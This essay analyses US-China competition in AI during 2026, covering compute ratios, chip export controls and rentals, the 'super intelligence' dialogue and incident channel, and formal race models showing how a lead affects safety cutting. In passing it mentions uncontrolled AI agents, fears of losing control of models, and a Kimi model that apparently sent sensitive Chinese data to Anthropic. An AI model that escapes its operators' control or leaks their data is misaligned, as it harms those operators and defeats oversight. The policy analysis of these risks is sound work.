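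| What is compared | United States and China, 2026 | Estimate from |
|---|---|---|
| Production of AI computing power | 50–100 to 1 | Fist and colleagues |
| Huawei's output against Nvidia's | 4 per cent, falling to 2 per cent in 2027 | Anthropic |
| Compute that companies can use | about 10 to 1 | Fist and colleagues |
| Best models | about 8 months apart | Fist and colleagues |

A large gap in compute can lead to a small gap in model capability because training keeps getting more efficient. Fist and colleagues think efficiency may be rising tenfold a year or faster. At tenfold a year, a company with a tenth of the compute could match a leading model about a year later, provided it had learned the newer methods. The actual lag is shorter, so either efficiency is rising faster or Chinese companies are gaining from copying. The comparison is rough because no company trains a model on all of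 its country's chips.

How each theory of arms control applies depends on whether the gap is measured in compute or in models. China is further behind the United States in compute than the Soviet Union was in warheads when it refused a freeze in 1964, but its models are close enough that someone who thinks parity leads to arms limits might expect serious negotiations now.

### Renting what China cannot buy

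Three successive US administrations have restricted sales of the best AI chips and chipmaking machines to China. If Chinese companies had only chips made in China, they would have 1 or 2 per cent as much new computing power as American companies. They have about 10 per cent because American technology still reaches them.

Fist and colleagues describe four routes by which China gets access to powerful chips. The US government has approved sales of some, including Nvidia's H200. Smugglers bring in others, and prosecutors have charged three people, including a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro, with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China. Foundries such as TSMC and Samsung may be making chips for Chinese front companies, because the US government does not enforce its rules against this. Chinese companies also rent American chips in other countries.

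Renting chips was legal because the export controls covered chip sales but not remote use. The White House has asserted that the Chinese company Moonshot AI trained Kimi K3, the best Chinese model, on Nvidia GB300 chips in Thailand. Nvidia could not have sold Moonshot those chips in China, where the most advanced chip Washington will license is the older H200.

The Commerce Department issued new restrictions on 16 November 2026 covering chips in overseas data centres where Chinese companies can rent computing power, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Bessent said later that week that remote access "has been curtailed".

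If the restrictions hold, Moonshot would lose the kind of access that the White House says it used for Kimi K3, and the gap in compute could widen the gap in models. But the restrictions may also increase demand for smuggling.

Fist and colleagues think tighter controls could raise the compute ratio to well over 100 to one, and that a full set of measures could extend the lead in models to more than two years. They attribute about seven months of that lead to stopping distillation, in which a company trains its model on the answers of a rival's better model. Together with the present lead of eight months, that makes 15 months. Chip controls, better security and faster construction of American data centres would have to add the other nine months or more.

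American companies' future lead in compute also depends on data centres that may not be built. China generated more than twice as much electricity as the United States in 2025, after drawing level in 2010. Most Americans in a Gallup poll opposed having an AI data centre in their area, and New York has paused permits for the largest ones. Harding and Nixon were in a similar position when they bargained with weapons that Congress might never have funded, although American companies already own their current chips.

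### The September agreement

On 20 September 2026, four days before Xi Jinping was due at the White House, Bessent met the Chinese vice-premier, He Lifeng, in Manhattan. Bessent proposed that each country notify the other of AI incidents serious enough to threaten national security. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he presented this as a channel for communication, well short of a treaty. The US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, said the talks excluded export controls on chips and chipmaking equipment, the issue Beijing has most consistently wanted to reopen.

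At first, Chinese officials did not say whether they accepted the American idea. On 24 September, China's commerce ministry announced that the two countries had held a first dialogue on AI within their regular trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

Both governments published the results of Xi's visit over the next two days. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) compares their wording. The White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue to exchange views on risks and benefits related to SI", with another exchange by November, and "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". President Trump prefers to call all AI "super intelligence". The White House said both leaders had agreed to use the term, but the Chinese foreign ministry's text uses "AI" throughout. The two versions are otherwise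 nearly identical.

Neither text defines an incident. Ben Berkowitz (2026) pointed out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was also unclear what each government would have to tell the other. A week later, Bessent was still describing a notification process he planned to propose, so the details were probably unsettled.

### Shenzhen

Bessent expected the dialogue to go further in November. He told an audience in New York on 10 November that the two sides would exchange methods for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026).

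Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, three days after the Commerce Department moved to restrict chip rentals. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that they agreed to draw up an action plan for the whole relationship. In Xinhua's Korean-language account, Xi called for closer coordination to prevent AI security risks and keep AI under human control, and Trump called for more cooperation on superintelligence, farm goods and energy. They did not resolve their disputes over AI chips and export controls, and *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) describes the meeting as much warmer in tone than in results.

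The next day, according to AsiaOne, Bessent said more specifically that the two presidents had agreed that AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions". Xi had made a narrower commitment with President Joe Biden in November 2024, when they agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The Chinese account of the Shenzhen meeting includes Xi's general remarks about human control but no military pledge.

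| Element | Who proposed it | Appears in | Limit on development |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular AI dialogue | Neither government claims it | Both governments' September texts | No |
| Channel for AI incidents | United States, 20 September | Both governments' September texts | No |
| Exchange of testing methods | Bessent announced it, 10 November | Bessent's speech | No |
| Humans in major military decisions | Bessent announced it, 20 November | Bessent's interview | No, it concerns use |

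Neither country accepted a limit on developing AI. Each may train any model on as many chips as it can get, and neither has to admit inspectors. The military pledge would restrict only how commanders use AI.

An emergency channel is also weak evidence about arms limits, because governments will agree to such a channel at almost any balance of power. Washington and Moscow set up their hotline in June 1963, when the Soviet Union was far behind in long-range missiles, and signed their first limits on those missiles nine years later.

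### Reasons given in public

Bessent argues for talks because both countries face dangers such as AI agents that nobody controls, and criminals or terrorists who might use AI for cyberattacks or biological weapons. He also thinks Chinese officials have become more worried about their own technology. He told Axios that they "didn't realize how powerful their open source models are", and gave the example of a Kimi model that sent sensitive Chinese data to Anthropic. This worry would explain China's interest in talks regardless of who is ahead, but Bessent is interpreting the other side's motives and is promoting his own policy.

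Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, supports the dialogue but wants to keep it small. He wrote that it "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" and rejected what he called a globalist scheme of control. Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, adds that Washington has asked the G20 group of large economies not to govern AI.

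Trump refuses limits because the United States is ahead. He has said that slowing down would help China catch up, according to Sedensky's *Bessent* (2026), an Associated Press story, and he told reporters in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails for the same reason. The fictional president in *AI 2027* takes a similar position. Bessent himself is less consistent. When Axios asked him about executives who fear losing control of their models, he replied, "Well, then they should slow down."

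China's public position is nearly the reverse of Kratsios's. On 23 October, Foreign Minister Wang Yi called for the two countries to discuss "globally applicable rules and standards" that would keep AI under human control, according to Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026). Wang did not say what the rules should forbid. A trailing state can gain from global standards even if they restrict nothing, because it gets an equal part in writing them.

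Chinese leaders have fears about AI besides losing control of it. In September China's spy chief warned that enemies could use AI for "cognitive" warfare and undermine political stability. A government worried mainly about this would want tighter control of AI at home and might have little interest in a treaty.

Each government has also suspected that the campaign to slow AI down was designed to help the other. After Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for stricter regulation and cooperation with China, Trump dismissed fears of AI catastrophe as a "sick conspiracy" to give China an advantage. Chinese officials and state-backed media accused Amodei of fearmongering to give the United States an advantage. The rhetoric had cooled by the time Xi reached Washington.

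### Would a longer lead make a deal easier?

Anthropic argues that the prospects for productive talks with China on safety are best "when the US maintains a large capabilities advantage". The company wants Washington to tighten controls on chips and stop distillation, which it thinks might secure a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028. It argues that such a lead would give the US leverage in talks. It also argues that in a close race, companies feel pressure to release models before testing them properly, and governments hesitate to regulate for fear of falling behind.

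Anthropic competes with Chinese companies and would profit from many of the measures it recommends, so it has an interest in this conclusion. It does offer some evidence that who leads matters for safety. By its count, only 3 of 13 top Chinese AI labs had published any safety test results as of 2025.

Fist and colleagues also want a longer lead, to gain time to manage the risks and to strengthen Washington's position in negotiations. But they regard any lead as fragile and want to prepare for a deal now. They suggest that the new dialogue work on common guidelines for AIs that do AI research, and on methods of verification. An inspector might rerun a small sample of a data centre's work, or read its power meters to infer whether it was training a model. None of these methods is ready, and by one optimistic count barely 50 people in the world are working on them.

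A longer lead can give a state more leverage without making a deal easier to find. In the earlier worked example, state A expects to finish the race ahead by 70 to 30, and both sides prefer any treaty that gives A between 65 and 75 points. If a longer lead raises A's expected result to 80, the acceptable range moves to between 75 and 85. A gets better terms, but the range is no wider. If the longer lead also makes A so comfortable that it loses only 1 point by racing instead of 5, A will insist on at least 79, and the range shrinks from ten points to six, making a deal harder to find.

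A longer lead would help more if China wrongly believed it would catch up, and so refused every treaty that the US would sign. Years of visibly falling further behind might then change China's mind, much as the American build-up of the 1980s may have helped to change Gorbachev's. Advocates of a longer lead could reasonably argue that China has refused nuclear limits because it expects to gain ground, and that Washington should not let it expect the same in AI.

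But leverage is useful only if a government is willing to trade it. Nixon gave up most of Safeguard to get a freeze on Soviet missiles. Greer kept chip controls out of the September talks, and Fist and colleagues want Congress to write some of the controls into law, which would make them harder for a president to offer. If Kratsios and Trump reject binding limits in principle, a longer lead would not bring a treaty closer, because the United States would not be seeking one.

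### Distrust and self-reliance

Opponents of the strategy argue that controls make China distrust American talk of shared risks. In the week that Trump and Xi talked of cooperating on AI, Washington restricted Chinese companies' access to chips they had been renting legally. A Chinese official who already believed that safety was a pretext for containment would have seen the restriction as confirmation. Bessent sees no contradiction, and says the military pledge has "nothing to do with competition". Governments can cooperate on one issue while competing on another, as Washington and Moscow did for decades, but this is easier when cooperating doesn't require either to accept its position in the competition.

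The other objection is that controls speed up China's efforts to make its own chips, and so cause the US to lose its lead in the long run. Bessent reports that Chinese companies have ordered few of the H200s they are allowed to buy "as they try to build out their own chip stack", though he thinks they are many years behind. Anthropic answers that Beijing was already investing heavily in chips before the controls began, and that Huawei's output is falling further behind Nvidia's.

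Both sides of this argument could be right about different periods. Export controls may widen the compute gap for several years but also strengthen the Chinese chip industry enough to close it eventually. A Chinese leader who expected this would see a treaty signed at the worst of the shortage as a way to make American dominance permanent. Washington would do better to negotiate during those years than to wait until they were nearly over.

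A long lead makes AI safer only if the leader spends some of that time on safety. American companies also race one another, and Lifland expects a closer contest among them than *AI 2027* described. A company two years ahead of Moonshot but two weeks ahead of its nearest American rival has very little time to spend on safety. Anthropic's argument about close races therefore also applies within the United States, where export controls don't help.

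### Models of a dangerous race

Economists and AI researchers have built formal models of how the size of a lead affects risk-taking. The best known for AI is *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman. In the model, each team has a level of ability and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest ability minus s builds powerful AI first. Its AI then causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

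A team values its own safe victory at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe victory at 1 − e, where e measures enmity. When e is 1, the team considers a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams, both know each other's ability, and the leader is ahead by Δ. The follower can win only by cutting its own safety to just below s − Δ, which is then also its average payoff. If it lets the leader win, it gets (1 − e)s. It will therefore not try to overtake as long as

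s ≤ Δ / e

The leader chooses the highest s that satisfies this, up to a maximum of 1. The risk of disaster is whatever remains.

| Lead (Δ), as a share of the speed gained by dropping all precautions | Risk when e = 1 | Risk when e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 0.25 | 75% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 0% |
| 1 | 0% | 0% |

These results favour Anthropic's side of the argument. If dropping every precaution would save a company 16 months (an invented figure), an eight-month lead counts as 0.5, and doubling it would remove the danger even between bitter enemies. The table also shows that halving the enmity reduces the danger as much as doubling the lead. A policy that lengthened the lead by making the rivals more hostile could therefore leave the risk unchanged.

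Armstrong and his co-authors also found that danger generally rises as teams learn more about each other's abilities. A leader who discovers that its rival is just behind has to cut corners. Bessent wants to move "from opaque to more transparency". Sharing news of accidents probably wouldn't add to this danger, but sharing test results might if they revealed an unexpectedly close race.

The model has strict assumptions. There is one race with one winner, the outcome depends on skill and recklessness but not luck, and nobody can steal an AI model, start a war or sign a treaty. A follower that is too far behind knows it has lost and gives up.

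If luck plays a part, a distant follower may gamble instead. *Go for Broke or Play It Safe?* (2007), by Axel Anderson and Luís Cabral, presents a general model of competition in which two rivals choose how much chance to allow into their progress. Patient players play it safe when far enough ahead and take risks when far enough behind. Under some conditions, both take risks when neither has much of a lead. Taking a risk in this model makes a player's own result less predictable. The model doesn't include disasters that harm everyone, so it applies to AI only by analogy.

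An example shows why the analogy might hold. Suppose winning is worth 100 points to a country, a rival's victory 20 and a disaster zero. A reckless shortcut carries a 20 per cent risk of disaster but, if it works, raises the country's chance of winning by 15 percentage points.

- A country that is level has a 50 per cent chance of winning. Caution is worth 60 points to it and the shortcut 57.6, so it stays cautious.
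- A country far behind has a 5 per cent chance. Caution is worth 24 points and the shortcut 28.8, so it gambles.

The trailing country takes risks because it has less to lose from a disaster. On this reasoning, a longer American lead could make American companies more careful and Chinese ones more reckless. If the effects of a Chinese accident would spread across borders, as Fist and colleagues expect, some of the harm would fall on the United States. The trailing side no longer has this incentive if it is so far behind that no shortcut could help, as in the last row of the first model, but nobody knows how long a lead in AI would have to be for that to happen.

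### Harder to count, easier to copy

AI strength is harder to measure than the battleships a naval attaché could count in 1921 or the silos the United States could count by satellite in 1972. The lead in AI ranges from eight months to 100 to one, depending on the measure. Rented chips complicate the count, since a GB300 in Thailand belongs to neither country but may be training a Chinese model. Companies also withhold their newest models, so the best published model may not show who is ahead. A ratio treaty would need an agreed measure, and if it set each country's share by present strength, China would want to count models and the United States would want to count chips.

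A lead in AI can also shrink suddenly. Soviet spies copied the design of the American plutonium bomb, but Soviet factories still had to make the plutonium for every weapon. A stolen AI model is a finished product, and anyone with enough chips can run it the same day. Fist and colleagues believe that AI companies cannot currently stop a capable state from stealing their models. Distillation is slower and gives the copier less, but it doesn't require spies. Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026) describes a memo in which Kratsios accused Chinese entities of "industrial-scale" campaigns to take American AI.

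On the other hand, leads in AI may compound, as they do in *AI 2027*, because AI models, unlike battleships, help to build their successors. Anthropic expects an advantage in compute to grow into an advantage in methods and then into a lasting lead.

Copying shrinks the American lead, while compounding widens it. If copying is stronger, the United States has reason to trade its lead soon, before it shrinks. If compounding is stronger, China has more reason to seek limits early and the United States has less reason to grant them. The evidence from 2026 supports either forecast, because the gap in compute is wide and may be widening while the models have stayed less than a year apart. An American official can look at the chips and expect to win by years, while a Chinese official can look at the models and expect to catch up. In the worked example, there is no treaty both sides would sign when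 their forecasts differ that much.
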